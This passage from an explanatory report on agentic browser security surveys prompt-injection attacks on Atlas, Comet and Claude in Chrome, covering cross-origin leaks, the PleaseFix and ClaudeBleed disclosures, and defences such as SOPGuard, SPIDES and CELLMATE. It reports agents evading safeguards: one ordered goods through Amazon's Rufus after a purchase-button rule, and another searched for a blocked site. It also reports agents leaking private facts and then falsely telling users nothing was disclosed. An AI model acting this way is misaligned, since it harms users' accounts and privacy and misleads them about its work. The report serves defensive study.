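3. Text on the page told the agent to include the iframe in its summary and enter the summary into a form.
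4. The agent did so.
5. The form submitted itself and sent the text to the attacker's server.

A script on the attacker's page couldn't have read the iframe. But the agent typed the text into the attacker's form, where the attacker could read it.

The attack also worked in reverse, with an iframe taking text from the page around it. This version is more worrying in practice. Sites with private information often refuse to load inside other pages, and browsers may withhold their cookies when they do. But a mail site that displays an advertisement in an iframe puts an outsider's content next to the user's email.

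The tests establish that the agents could cross between origins, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. The injected text was simplified, and OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The researchers didn't find an instruction that worked on the other three products. In a separate test, all three refused to follow a page's instructions even when the user told them to do whatever the page said. Claude for Chrome did follow instructions in an iframe to alter a page from another origin, but only after the user confirmed the action. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and how the other products would perform now is unconfirmed.

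I think the result is still important because the user's safety in the four more capable products depends on the model recognizing and resisting the hostile text. In an ordinary browser, the attacker's script would fail every time. The researchers recommended in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave milder advice on their website in April, urging caution and warning about Claude for Chrome in particular.

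### From a private page to a public one

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents leaked data from one site while working on another. They had the agent complete a task on a page with private information, such as a bank account or a pharmacy record, and then gave it a harmless task on a second site, such as replying to a post. The second site contained a planted request for the information from the first. The private details were already in the agent's history, so the attacker didn't have to get the agent back into the first site.

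The benchmark, SOPBench, combines ten kinds of private page with five places where a leak could do harm: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, so no real data was at risk. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the planted text asked for.

They tested Atlas and Comet by hand, with three runs for each of the 50 combinations. Atlas leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs with GPT-5.5. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

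The open-source browser BrowserOS allowed more runs and more elaborate attacks. With GPT-5.4, a manually written instruction on Reddit extracted data from an HR page in 3 per cent of runs. When another model repeatedly rewrote the instruction to make it more effective, the rate rose to 49 per cent. On Google Forms, the manually written version worked in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page.

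Some leaks happened without an attacker. When the researchers embedded a private page in an iframe and asked BrowserOS to summarize the whole page into a text box, it copied the private data every time. It's debatable whether this is a violation, since the user asked for everything on the page. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited a private page and then a public one, with no planted text.

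The same researchers built a defence, SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. If the agent is about to write something from one site into another, SOPGuard pauses it and asks the user. In the main tests, it reduced the leaks to zero and made tasks 2 to 6 per cent slower.

Labelling is harder for an agent than for a script because an agent may summarize or combine what it has read. SOPGuard has the model identify which earlier pages a new piece of text came from. Hostile text might also cause the model to misidentify these sources, although the researchers' attempts to do this had little success.

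### Trail of Bits and an extended policy

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) offers a more general account of these attacks. The security company divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It then identifies four kinds of unwanted flow between them:

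| Flow | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Untrusted text enters the conversation | The agent reads a hostile page |
| Private data enters the conversation | The agent reads the mailbox |
| The conversation changes the user's browsing state | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| Data leaves the conversation | The agent opens a web address that contains the data |

The first flow alone can make the agent give false answers. If the fourth is also present, an attacker can extract the conversation. If the second is present as well, the attacker can also extract anything the agent can read in the user's accounts. Each step may look harmless by itself. For example, browsers routinely open web addresses, but an address can contain private data such as somebody's name.

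Trail of Bits compares the full combination to cross-site request forgery, because the browser reuses the user's cookies for requests that an outsider chose. It is worse in one respect, because an agent can read the mail site's reply and pass it on, whereas an attacker who forges a request can change something on the site but can't see the reply. The company demonstrated such attacks on several products but didn't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the vendors have fixed the problems.

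As a long-term remedy, the company proposes to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation:

- With no origins on the list, the agent could send requests anywhere.
- With one, it could send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it could send none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

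This would have stopped the attack on Atlas, where the agent had read two origins before it filled in the form. But it would also stop a lot of useful work. If the user asked an agent to find the order number in an email and enter it in the shoe shop's return form, the agent would not be allowed to submit the return after reading the email and the form.

### Many tasks have to cross sites

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because moving information between sites is often the purpose of the task. In one of their examples, a user wants laptop specifications from several shops collected in a note-taking app. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in their benchmark, 22 need information to pass from one origin to another.

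In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) wrote that agents inherently need to work across websites, but that a compromised agent without restrictions would effectively bypass Site Isolation, which keeps different sites' pages in separate processes. Chrome therefore uses "origin sets" to limit the agent to sites relevant to its task.

The policy isn't sufficient because a lot of harm can happen within one origin. A planted review at the shoe shop might lead the agent to post the customer's address as a public comment, or to buy a second pair. The review, the address and the checkout are all within the shop's origin, so a rule about crossing between origins wouldn't apply.

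This explains why SOPGuard did much worse in the new tests. Between 53 and 73 per cent of attacks succeeded against it, depending on the model, compared with none in its creators' main tests. SOPBench covers only leaks between origins. In the new benchmark, 26 of the 56 attacks stay within one origin, and 28 aim at an unauthorized action rather than a leak. The new tests were also deliberately harsh, because for most attacks Zverev and colleagues assumed that once the main model had read the hostile instruction, the attacker could dictate what it did next.

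Their own system, SPIDES, relies on labels for individual parts of a page. The shop would mark customer reviews as untrusted and the saved address as private, and list who may receive the address. The agent would then see a placeholder instead of the review. It could pass the hidden text to a second model without browser access, or reveal the text to itself. After revealing an untrusted review, it would need the user's approval for any click on a site where the user might have an account.

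SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67 to 86 per cent of the ordinary tasks. It required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed the user would judge every request correctly, which real users won't always do.

The biggest obstacle is that websites would have to supply the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, and expect them to take little extra work. Without them, the browser can identify only the origin of a piece of text, and the shop's prices, its customers' reviews and the user's saved address all have the same origin.

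## How does a browser decide that a person clicked?

A browser records whether anyone has clicked, but it can't tell which text led an agent to click. It checks this record, called user activation, before letting a page use features that scripts could abuse if they were always available, such as opening new windows. The design assumes that a click comes from a person who chose to make it. An agent's click can pass too, because the browser checks how the click reached the page, not who chose to make it.

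### Which actions count, and for how long

Under the HTML Standard, which a group of browser makers called WHATWG (2024) maintains, three kinds of action count as a person interacting with the page: pressing a key, pressing a mouse button, and lifting a finger or stylus from the screen. The Escape key and the browser's own shortcuts don't count. Moving the mouse and turning its wheel don't count either, because people don't necessarily do these things to interact with the page, according to MDN's *Sticky activation*.

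For each window, the browser stores the time of the last activation and works out two states from it:

```
sticky     =  now >= last
transient  =  now >= last  and  now < last + duration
```

A page has sticky activation if somebody has interacted with it at least once, and transient activation if somebody has done so within the last few seconds. The browser determines both from the stored time of the latest interaction. This time starts at positive infinity, so both states are false until the first click or key press. When certain features use up transient activation, the browser sets the stored time to negative infinity. Sticky activation remains true because every moment is later than that, but transient activation becomes false because negative infinity plus a few seconds is still negative infinity.

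Each browser chooses how long transient activation lasts. WHATWG expects a few seconds at most, so that users can connect what the page does with what they just did. In Chrome, it lasted about one second when Google described the browser's current model in *Making user activation consistent across APIs*. According to text/plain's blog post *Browser Basics User Gestures* (2020, later updated), Chrome has used five seconds since February 2019 and still did in June 2025. In *increase transient activation duration to 5s* (2022), Rousso proposed the same figure for WebKit, Safari's engine, to match other browsers.

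Suppose that the shoe shop's return page has a "Print label" button that opens the label in a new window. With a five-second limit, the record might change like this:

| Seconds since loading | Event | Stored time | Sticky | Transient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The page loads | +∞ | No | No |
| 10 | The customer clicks "Print label" | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | The page opens the label | −∞ | Yes | No |
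| 12 | The page tries to open an advertisement, and the browser blocks it | −∞ | Yes | No |
| 30 | The customer types a letter in the form | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | The customer has done nothing more | 30 | Yes | No |

Opening a window usually uses up the activation, according to MDN's *Transient activation*. WebKit's *The User Activation API* lists three other actions that use it up: requesting permission to send notifications, showing a payment request, and opening the device's share menu.

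A click activates the frame that received it, the pages that contain that frame, and any frames inside it that share its origin. When one frame uses up the activation, the browser cancels it in every frame on the page. Without this rule, a site could fill a page with hidden frames and open a window from each of them after one click.

A change to the HTML Standard also preserves sticky activation when the user moves to another page of the same origin. WebKit adopted the change after klee (2026) requested it in *Carry over sticky activation for same-origin navigations and traversals*. One click near the start of the shoe return could therefore count as sticky activation on the shop's later pages.

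### What the check protects

Text/plain and WebKit list many features that depend on user activation. The table gives some of them, with the kind of abuse that each restriction makes harder:

| Feature | What a page could otherwise do |
| --- | --- |
| Opening a new window | Bury the user in pop-up advertisements |
| Filling the whole screen | Imitate the browser's address bar or a login screen |
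| Writing to the clipboard | Replace a bank account number that the user has copied |
| Opening a file picker | Interrupt the user with requests for files |
| Showing a payment request | Present a bill that the user didn't ask for |
| Asking to send notifications | Repeat the question on every visit |
| Letting page scripts read an autofilled password | Collect the password as soon as the page loads |

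Text/plain calls the check one of the weakest protections against abusive sites, though also one of the simplest to build. It mostly prevents annoyance, and more serious features usually have a second barrier, such as the file picker, where the user still has to choose a file.

A browser may show a saved password as dots but keep the page's scripts from reading it until the user clicks or types. This restriction matters most for an agent in the user's own browser. If the browser counts the agent's click as the user's, the page can read the password and the login can go ahead.

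Browsers have no general rule that an ordinary account action must follow a human click. Ordering shoes, deleting a message and posting a comment are all requests to a server, and a script on the site's own page can send them without one.

### Trusted and untrusted clicks

A page's script can call `click()` on a button, and the browser then acts as if someone had clicked it. User activation would be useless if these clicks counted, so browsers attach a flag named `isTrusted` to every event. The flag is false for a click made with `click()`, and under WHATWG's HTML standard, only events with a true flag can count.

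There are two common explanations of the isTrusted flag. A bug report at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, quotes draft standards in which a trusted event is one generated by the user agent (the standards' term for a browser) rather than by a script. Google's *Event.isTrusted Sample* describes a trusted event as one "generated by a user action such as mouse click". Both descriptions fit a person clicking a mouse, but only the first fits a click that a program outside the page tells the browser to make, because the browser generates that event without any user action.

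Such a program can reach the browser in several ways:

| How the click is made | Common uses | `isTrusted` | Counts as user activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A script on the page calls `click()` | The site's own features | False | No |
| WebDriver | Automated testing | True | Yes |
| Chrome DevTools Protocol | Debugging, testing, browser agents | True | Yes |
| The operating system | Assistive software, remote desktops | True | Yes |

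Despite the "No" in the first row, a script can still open a pop-up if a person has clicked elsewhere on the page within the last few seconds, because activation applies to the whole window.

**WebDriver**, part of W3C's work on web testing, is a standard way for a separate program to control a browser (W3C, *WebDriver*, 2017). According to a message about Chrome's plans, *Automating W3C Test Execution with WebDriver for Pointer Events* (2015), Chrome would inject simulated input "exactly as if it came from the OS-level input APIs". In *WebDriver Input API Design Doc*, samuong (2016) explained that working at this low level would let tests exercise the browser's own input code as well as the page's. Firefox takes a similar approach, which a comment in Mozilla's source code calls "virtualized device input".

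A browser test in Mozilla's code repository first confirms that a page has neither kind of activation, then makes an automated click and confirms that the page has both. People who run the test by hand are told to "Click anywhere in the document", so a person and a program can pass the same test.

**The Chrome DevTools Protocol** is the interface behind Chrome's tools for developers. A program can use it to press the mouse button at a chosen point on the page:

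```
{
  "method": "Input.dispatchMouseEvent",
  "params": { "type": "mousePressed", "x": 412, "y": 630, "button": "left" }
}
```

A second message, of type `mouseReleased`, completes the click. The copy of the protocol's reference published by React Native, an app-building toolkit, describes this command as sending a mouse event to the page. Like the browser's requests to the shop, the message has no field for the user's instruction.

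A program can also move the pointer and click through the operating system. The browser receives this input much as it receives input from a real mouse. Unlike the DevTools command, this method lets the program click anything on the screen, including the browser's own permission prompts.

### The route that agents use

Claude in Chrome almost certainly uses the DevTools Protocol. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says the extension needs Chrome's `debugger` permission to click buttons, type text and take screenshots. This permission gives an extension access to the protocol. The page doesn't name the commands Claude sends, but `Input.dispatchMouseEvent` is the obvious one for a click.

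It is unconfirmed which route ChatGPT's extension, Gemini in Chrome and Comet use. Vendors have a reason to avoid clicks made by page scripts, since the browser could block a return label or a payment request that depends on user activation. But for many errands the choice makes little difference, because a page script can still click an ordinary "Submit return" button, and the shop receives the same form with the same session cookie.

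When Claude clicks "Print label", the browser treats the click as a recent user action and opens the label. It would do the same if a planted review had led Claude to the button, or if Claude were running a scheduled task with nobody at the computer. User activation therefore shows how the input arrived but not who decided to send it.

### Clickjacking

Clicks were an unreliable sign of what a person wants long before browser agents existed. In clickjacking, an attacker gets a person to click on something without realizing what it is. For example, a hostile page could load the shop's checkout in an invisible frame and place its "Buy" button over a visible "Play video" button. The visitor tries to play the video, but the browser delivers the click to the shop. If the browser also sends the shop's session cookie, the order goes through.

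In a clickjacking attack, the click passes all the browser's checks because a person made it with a real mouse and it landed on the shop's own button. A site can prevent the basic version of this attack by refusing to load inside other pages.

In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) showed that the defences of the time were not enough. They designed new versions of the attack and tested them on more than 2,000 people recruited online. Depending on the version, between 43 and 98 per cent fell for it. In one version, the attacker asked the user to double-click, and a real consent window appeared under the pointer between the two clicks, so the second click approved access to the user's data.

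They traced all these attacks to the user acting on a sensitive button outside its proper context. In their proposed defence, sites mark sensitive buttons, and the browser checks that the user can see a marked button properly and has had time to react to it.

Text/plain describes a related trick called gesture jacking. A hostile page prompts the visitor to hold down the Enter key, then uses the resulting activation to open another site in a pop-up, where the held key may confirm a transaction.

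These defences help an agent much less than a person. They counter clickjacking, which hides what a click will do, but prompt injection can give an agent a false reason to click without hiding anything. A browser can check that the "Buy" button is fully visible and has been on the screen for several seconds. An agent that has identified the button correctly and had plenty of time may still click it because it read in a review that the return required a purchase.

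### When a click is good evidence of permission

A click can be a sensible way to give permission if it has a specific meaning. The best case for this is in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues. They wanted phones and computers to give apps access to things such as the camera without asking for broad permission in advance or interrupting the user with prompts.

Their solution was a special button, which they called an access control gadget. The operating system supplies the button, and an app can place it in its own window. For a camera, it would work roughly as follows:

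1. The app reserves a space for the system's camera button.
2. The system draws the button and prevents the app from covering or changing it.
3. The user presses the button.
4. The system confirms that the press is authentic and lets the app take a photo.

The user gives permission by doing what they already wanted to do. The app gets only the access that the action needs, which is close to least privilege. Roesner and colleagues built a prototype and concluded that the approach was promising.

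User activation on the web is much cruder than a gadget, where a click has one meaning and the system controls both how the button looks and what it does. The browser can't tell from a click on "Print label" that the customer wants a new window, and the page could use the same click to write to the clipboard instead.

An agent weakens the last part of this argument. If the system accepts the agent's clicks, the gadget still limits the app to one photo, but the press is no longer evidence that the user wanted a photo. The system could instead accept only physical input, but then the user has to press the button personally. Anthropic's integration with the password manager 1Password is similar to requiring physical input. When Claude needs a login, the user approves the request with a fingerprint or another biometric check, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude. The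 biometric check is better evidence that a person is present than a click in the page, but it covers only the login.

### Why browsers accept clicks from software

Browsers could refuse clicks that don't come from a physical mouse or touchscreen. This would stop some agents but also shut out many people with disabilities.

A blind person may use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud and activates a button on command. Someone who can press only one switch may use software that highlights each control in turn and selects the highlighted one when they press the switch. Voice control turns spoken words into clicks. In each case, software produces the click from another user action. WHATWG tells browsers to let people activate buttons by keyboard or voice, and to produce a `click` event when they do.

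A browser can't easily make an exception for approved assistive software, because an agent can use the same operating system interfaces. A label that identified a screen reader to every website would also reveal something about the user's health. Assistive software and agents also overlap, since a person who can't use a mouse may well choose a browser agent as their assistive technology.

Developers also depend on software input. A shop testing its "Print label" button needs an automated click that counts as user activation, or the browser will block the window the button opens and the test will fail. Browser makers have added a WebDriver command that uses up the activation, so developers can test what happens when it runs out.

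These arguments are strongest for input that arrives through the operating system. Chrome can detect when an extension is using the DevTools Protocol, and it shows the user a notice during that time. It could plausibly also mark the extension's clicks so that the page can identify them, without affecting screen readers. The shop could then decide how to handle those clicks. If Chrome blocked them instead, both tests and agents would break.

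### The `navigator.webdriver` flag

Browsers already have one such mark, although it covers the whole browser and not individual clicks. A page can read a property named `navigator.webdriver`, which is true when the browser reports that automation controls it. MDN's *Navigator* gives these conditions:

| Browser | When the flag is true |
| --- | --- |
| Chrome | Someone starts it with the `--enable-automation` or `--headless` option, or with `--remote-debugging-port` set to 0 |
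| Firefox | Someone starts it with the `--marionette` option or switches on the `marionette.enabled` setting |

An ordinary copy of Chrome with an agent extension meets none of these conditions, so the flag should be false while Claude works there. It may be true in a fresh browser that a program starts for the agent. So the flag is least likely to be true in the user's own browser, where the agent can usually use the most logged-in accounts.

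Shekyan (2017), in *Intent to Implement & Ship*, proposed the `navigator.webdriver` flag for Chrome so that websites would have a standard signal of automation instead of relying on obscure clues. Mike West, an editor of the revised cookie standard, compared it to an "evil bit", a joke among network engineers about harmful traffic that is labeled as harmful. Others pointed out that anyone could remove the flag with a script or build a version of Chrome without it. Shekyan agreed that it wasn't a protection and said that it was for cooperating browsers. Mozilla's *Add navigator.webdriver attribute* likewise warns that the flag isn't a "fool-proof" way to detect automation.

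The `navigator.webdriver` flag can be wrong even in a cooperative browser. Under the WebDriver standard, it is true while the browser is under remote control and false when that control ends. In the Firefox bug report *navigator.webdriver active flag has to be bound to the WebDriver session lifetime*, whimboo noted that Firefox still needed to tie the flag to the period of control.

### Marking an agent's form submissions

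WebMCP, a newer proposal, marks some of an agent's actions individually. It would let a website describe its functions as tools that an agent can call instead of finding and clicking the right buttons. According to Agile Brand Guide, engineers at Google and Microsoft edit the proposal, and the current draft dates from 26 August 2026. The draft comes from a W3C community group and isn't a W3C standard. Chrome has been testing WebMCP with websites that sign up for a trial.

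Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, explain how a site can turn an existing form into a tool. For the shoe return, the steps would be:

1. The shop adds a name and a description to its return form, in two new HTML attributes.
2. The agent calls the tool and supplies the item and the reason for the return.
3. Chrome fills in the form, which stays visible to the customer.
4. The customer clicks "Submit". If the shop has added an attribute named `toolautosubmit`, Chrome submits the form without waiting for the customer.
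5. The page receives a `submit` event with a flag named `agentInvoked`, which is true if an agent triggered the submission.

The shop's page could use the flag to show a summary before an agent's return goes through:

```
form.addEventListener("submit", (event) => {
  if (event.agentInvoked) {
    event.preventDefault();
    showSummary();
  }
});
```

*Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, by developers of a popular toolkit for building websites, reports that the `agentInvoked` flag identified forms an agent had submitted, but not forms it had only filled in. If an agent picked the wrong shoes on a return form and the customer clicked "Submit" without checking, the shop might record the return as entirely the customer's work. Klepper and Beaufort say that a separate Chrome event, `toolactivated`, occurs once the fields are filled. The Angular developers found that it came only after submission,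 so the trial version may not have matched the documentation.

An agent can also ignore the tool and use the form as a person would, with trusted clicks and typing. Klepper and Beaufort describe `agentInvoked` only for forms that a site has declared as tools, so a shop that relied on the flag would probably treat those clicks as the customer's.

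## What happens when an agent with a live login goes wrong?

A shop treats an agent's click on "Buy" as the customer's, so a mistaken click takes effect just as an intended one does. The damage depends on how often the agent does something its user didn't want and how much the login lets it do. Vendors work mostly on making agents go wrong less often. A better model doesn't change what a login permits, because the site's operator controls that.

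### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average loss over many tasks. For an agent working in a session, it is:

```
expected loss per task  =  sum of  p(i) × c(i)
                           over every action i that the session permits
```

Here p(i) is the chance that the agent takes action i against the user's wishes, and c(i) is the harm if it does. A better model lowers p(i), while narrower authority removes from the sum the terms for actions the agent can no longer take.

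The table works this out for 1,000 shoe returns. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Unwanted action | Times in 1,000 returns | Cost each time | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returning the wrong item from the order | 6 | €10 | €60 |
| Buying a second pair | 3 | €80 | €240 |
| Posting the customer's address and past orders in a public review | 1 | €600 | €600 |
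| Total | 10 | | €900 |

A model that made half as many mistakes of every kind would reduce the total to €450. If the agent instead kept its old model but could only read this one order and submit one return, the second and third rows would disappear, leaving €60. A better model alone would have to make a fifteenth as many mistakes to reach that total.

This comparison depends on where the losses come from. If T is the expected loss from actions the task needs and E is the expected loss from everything else, then:

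```
now:                  T + E
half the error rate:  (T + E) / 2
authority cut:        T
```

Cutting the agent's authority is better than halving its error rate whenever E is larger than T. In the example, E is €840 and T is €60, so cutting authority is better. Halving the error rate would be better for an agent whose only likely mistake was returning the wrong item.

The formula uses a fixed chance for each mistake, but an attacker can choose the most expensive action the session allows. If the agent's authority were limited to the task, the attacker could still spoil returns. But even if all ten mistakes became wrong returns, the loss would be €100, well below €450.

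### How often planted instructions work

For an attack, p combines the chance that the agent encounters hostile instructions with the chance that it follows them. Published tests measure only the second chance. How often agents encounter hostile instructions on ordinary websites is unconfirmed, so these tests alone aren't enough to put real numbers into the formula.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against 123 planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time when the extension worked without human approval, and 11.2 per cent of the time after Anthropic added safeguards, according to results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Willison called the lower rate "a catastrophic failure rate". Whether the current extension does better on the same test is unconfirmed.

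Tests by outsiders give very different figures:

| Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WASP | Fixed attacks on two websites, with models from 2024 and 2025 | Under 17% with OpenAI's o1, under 7% with four others |
| SOPBench, 2026 | A planted request for data from a page the agent had just read, in Atlas and Comet | 61 to 67% |
| Hossen's consent page and webhook, 2026 | A note that said an approval or setup step was needed, with no defence | 100% |

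The WASP figures come from *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the benchmark and describes its attacks as too weak to challenge a defence. The newer models did worse in the newer tests, but the tests use different attacks and define success differently, so the results don't show that models have become easier to mislead. A low figure may also only reflect a lack of effort by the attackers, since repeatedly rewriting one SOPBench instruction made it far more effective.

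Even an agent that follows only 1 per cent of hostile instructions has a 63 per cent chance of following at least one if it encounters 100 of them and the attempts are independent.

### PleaseFix

PleaseFix is a family of attacks that Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, first disclosed in March 2026. In August it presented attacks on five products at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes what each attack needed and how far it got:

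| Product | How the attack began | What the agent reached | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude in Chrome | The user asked for a summary of an inbox that held a malicious email | Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, X and Claude accounts | Theft of email, sharing of the whole Drive, takeover of the other three accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | The user asked the agent to accept a malicious calendar invitation | Local files and an unlocked 1Password extension | Theft of files and the password vault, with the user locked out |
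| ChatGPT Atlas | The agent followed a link under a social media post | WhatsApp and Amazon | Phishing messages, and an order sent to the attacker's address |
| Gemini in Chrome | One click planted false entries in the browsing history | An Amazon Web Services account | Deletion of live servers |
| Edge with Copilot | The same | The browsing history | A leak of the whole history |

In separate attacks, Comet and Gemini gave the attacker control of the user's computer through developer tools running on it, and Edge corrupted a database.

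In the attack on Claude, the agent had far more authority than its task required. The user wanted a summary, which requires reading some email. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacker started a login or password reset at Slack and X, and the agent watched Gmail for the codes and passed them on. A credential limited to reading email would have prevented the sharing of the Drive, but it wouldn't necessarily have protected the Slack and X accounts, because the attacker needed only the codes and some way to receive them.

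The Amazon attack got around a rule OpenAI had set for Atlas. The rule stopped the agent from pressing the final purchase button, so the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order instead. The rule covered only the button, and the logged-in session still permitted the purchase through Rufus.

Zenity shows that these attacks are possible but doesn't say how many attempts each one took. It also has a commercial interest in the subject and had announced $125 million in new funding earlier that week, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. CTech reports that some of the five vendors issued fixes and others said the behaviour was intended.

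The known responses to individual attacks are as follows:

- **Anthropic** received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative", a label that usually means a company doesn't plan to treat a report as a flaw. SecurityWeek described the attack as still unpatched in August.
- **Perplexity** learned of the Comet attack in October 2025. According to Particle News' *Zenity Labs Details PleaseFix Flaws in Agentic Browsers*, Zenity got past a first fix in January, and an update on 13 February closed the calendar route. Zenity says it bypassed the block on local files twice in all. Whether any bypass still works is unconfirmed.
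- **OpenAI** acknowledged the report in January 2026 and retired Atlas days after the talk. Whether the same attacks work in the ChatGPT desktop app, which was to take over Atlas's agentic browsing according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), is unconfirmed.
- **Google and Microsoft** also received reports. Whether they have fixed the attacks in the table is unconfirmed.

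Michael Bargury, one of Zenity's founders, doesn't expect patches to be enough. In the summary of his conference talk *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls the behaviour "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and says the vendors rely mainly on safety training for the model.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers. It is unconfirmed whether criminals have used PleaseFix, and PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". But it describes Zenity's conference talk, and neither Zenity nor the press coverage identifies a real user who lost anything.

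### ClaudeBleed

ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Claude in Chrome, let another browser extension send Claude instructions. The security company LayerX reported it to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. An attack required the user to have a malicious extension installed alongside Claude's. The malicious extension needed no permissions, so Chrome would not have warned the user that it could read their data.

Without permissions, the malicious extension couldn't read the user's email. Claude could, and it accepted messages from any script running on the claude.ai website without checking who had put the script there. LayerX calls Claude a confused deputy. In its demonstrations, Claude:

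- shared a file from Google Drive with an outsider
- sent an email on the attacker's behalf
- copied source code from a private GitHub repository
- summarized the last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

The malicious extension sent its instructions through a channel that Claude's extension trusted, so even a model that ignored every instruction on a web page might have obeyed them. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the malicious extension could supply the answer itself. LayerX found that an approval wasn't firmly tied to a particular action, whereas European law requires payment approvals to be tied to a specific payment.

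Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. Its 6 May update added new approval steps instead. LayerX found that these steps didn't apply in Claude's "Act without asking" mode, and that a malicious extension could start a session without them even if the user had chosen the safer setting.

Two months later, another company, Manifold Security, reported two unpatched flaws in the 7 July version. In TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, the company says artificial clicks could start sensitive tasks despite checks meant to confirm that a real user had clicked. It is unconfirmed whether these flaws were still unpatched in October.

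CyberScoop describes LayerX's work as a proof of concept, and LayerX doesn't report any attack on a real user.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also do damage without reading any hostile text. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that the agent "may make mistakes on complex workflows". An agent asked to clear out newsletters might delete a receipt, and one asked to reply to a colleague might send the reply to the whole team. Some mistakes are easy to reverse, because shops accept returns and many mail services keep deleted messages for a while, but a sent email usually can't be recalled. It is unconfirmed how often browser agents mistakenly buy things, delete data or send messages in real accounts.

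A September 2026 study measured a less obvious mistake, in which the agent reveals a private fact through the option it picks. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, gave agents two tasks in a row on different websites. In one example:

1. The user tells the agent not to reveal their other accounts or personal details to any website.
2. The agent checks the user's role in a trade union's list of members.
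3. The agent registers the user for a community event on another site. It can register through one of several organizations, including the union, or choose "Continue without an organization".

Either choice completes the registration. If the agent picks the union, the event site's log shows that the user is probably a member. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching organization in 90.3 per cent of sessions.

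The researchers built 20 such scenarios and tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent revealed a private fact in 61.1 per cent of the 7,630 sessions in which it had learned one. The rate ranged from 56.6 per cent for Gemini to 69.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

An agent might pick the union by chance, or because it prefers the first option on a page. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the options and varied the private fact between runs. Agents picked a given option 61.1 per cent of the time when it matched the fact they had learned, but 1.2 per cent of the time when they had learned a different one. The researchers also ran sessions in which the agent went straight to the second site and knew nothing about the user. These agents picked the neutral option in 87.2 per cent of sessions, compared with 31.2 per cent for agents that had learned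 a fact.

In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the private fact it had learned, but it then revealed the fact in 56.7 per cent of them. In 34.5 per cent of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal, so users couldn't rely on the agent's report either.

Some facts leaked much more than others. For each scenario, Shahriar and colleagues took the rate at which informed agents picked the matching option and subtracted the rate for uninformed agents. The difference averaged 83 percentage points for facts such as occupation, subscription tier and security settings, but under 3 points for the name of the user's bank or health provider. Agents were also more likely to leak a fact if the first task had required them to use it.

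The websites were simple and synthetic, and the agents kept their full history between tasks, so the rates may differ for commercial products on real sites. A single leak may also do little harm. But if the user is logged in to the second site, that site can link the leaked fact to a named account. A record of how someone recovers their password could also help an attacker.

Narrower authority at the second site wouldn't prevent these leaks, because the user asked the agent to register for the event. In the formula, the loss belongs to T. The researchers suggest that agents should prefer the neutral option where one exists and carry less information from one task to the next.

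### A test of narrower authority

Meng and colleagues tested what happens when an agent keeps its login but can send only the requests its task needs. Their system, CELLMATE, is a Chrome extension that works in five steps:

1. The website publishes a list that gives each important kind of request a name, such as "PlaceOrder".
2. The site or a trusted third party writes policies that allow or forbid these actions. A policy can include a condition, such as a maximum price.
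3. A language model reads the user's task and picks the smallest set of policies that covers it. It doesn't see any web pages at this stage, so planted text can't influence the choice.
4. The user confirms or changes the selection.
5. The extension checks every request from the agent's browser session and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

For the shoe return, the result might look like this:

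```
GET  /orders/5512          ReadOrder      allow
POST /orders/5512/return   SubmitReturn   allow
POST /checkout             PlaceOrder     block
```

The session cookie would still permit the purchase, but CELLMATE would block the request before it left the browser. CELLMATE works on requests because clicks are hard to regulate. For example, when the researchers blocked an agent from going directly to a website, the agent searched for the site and clicked on the result.

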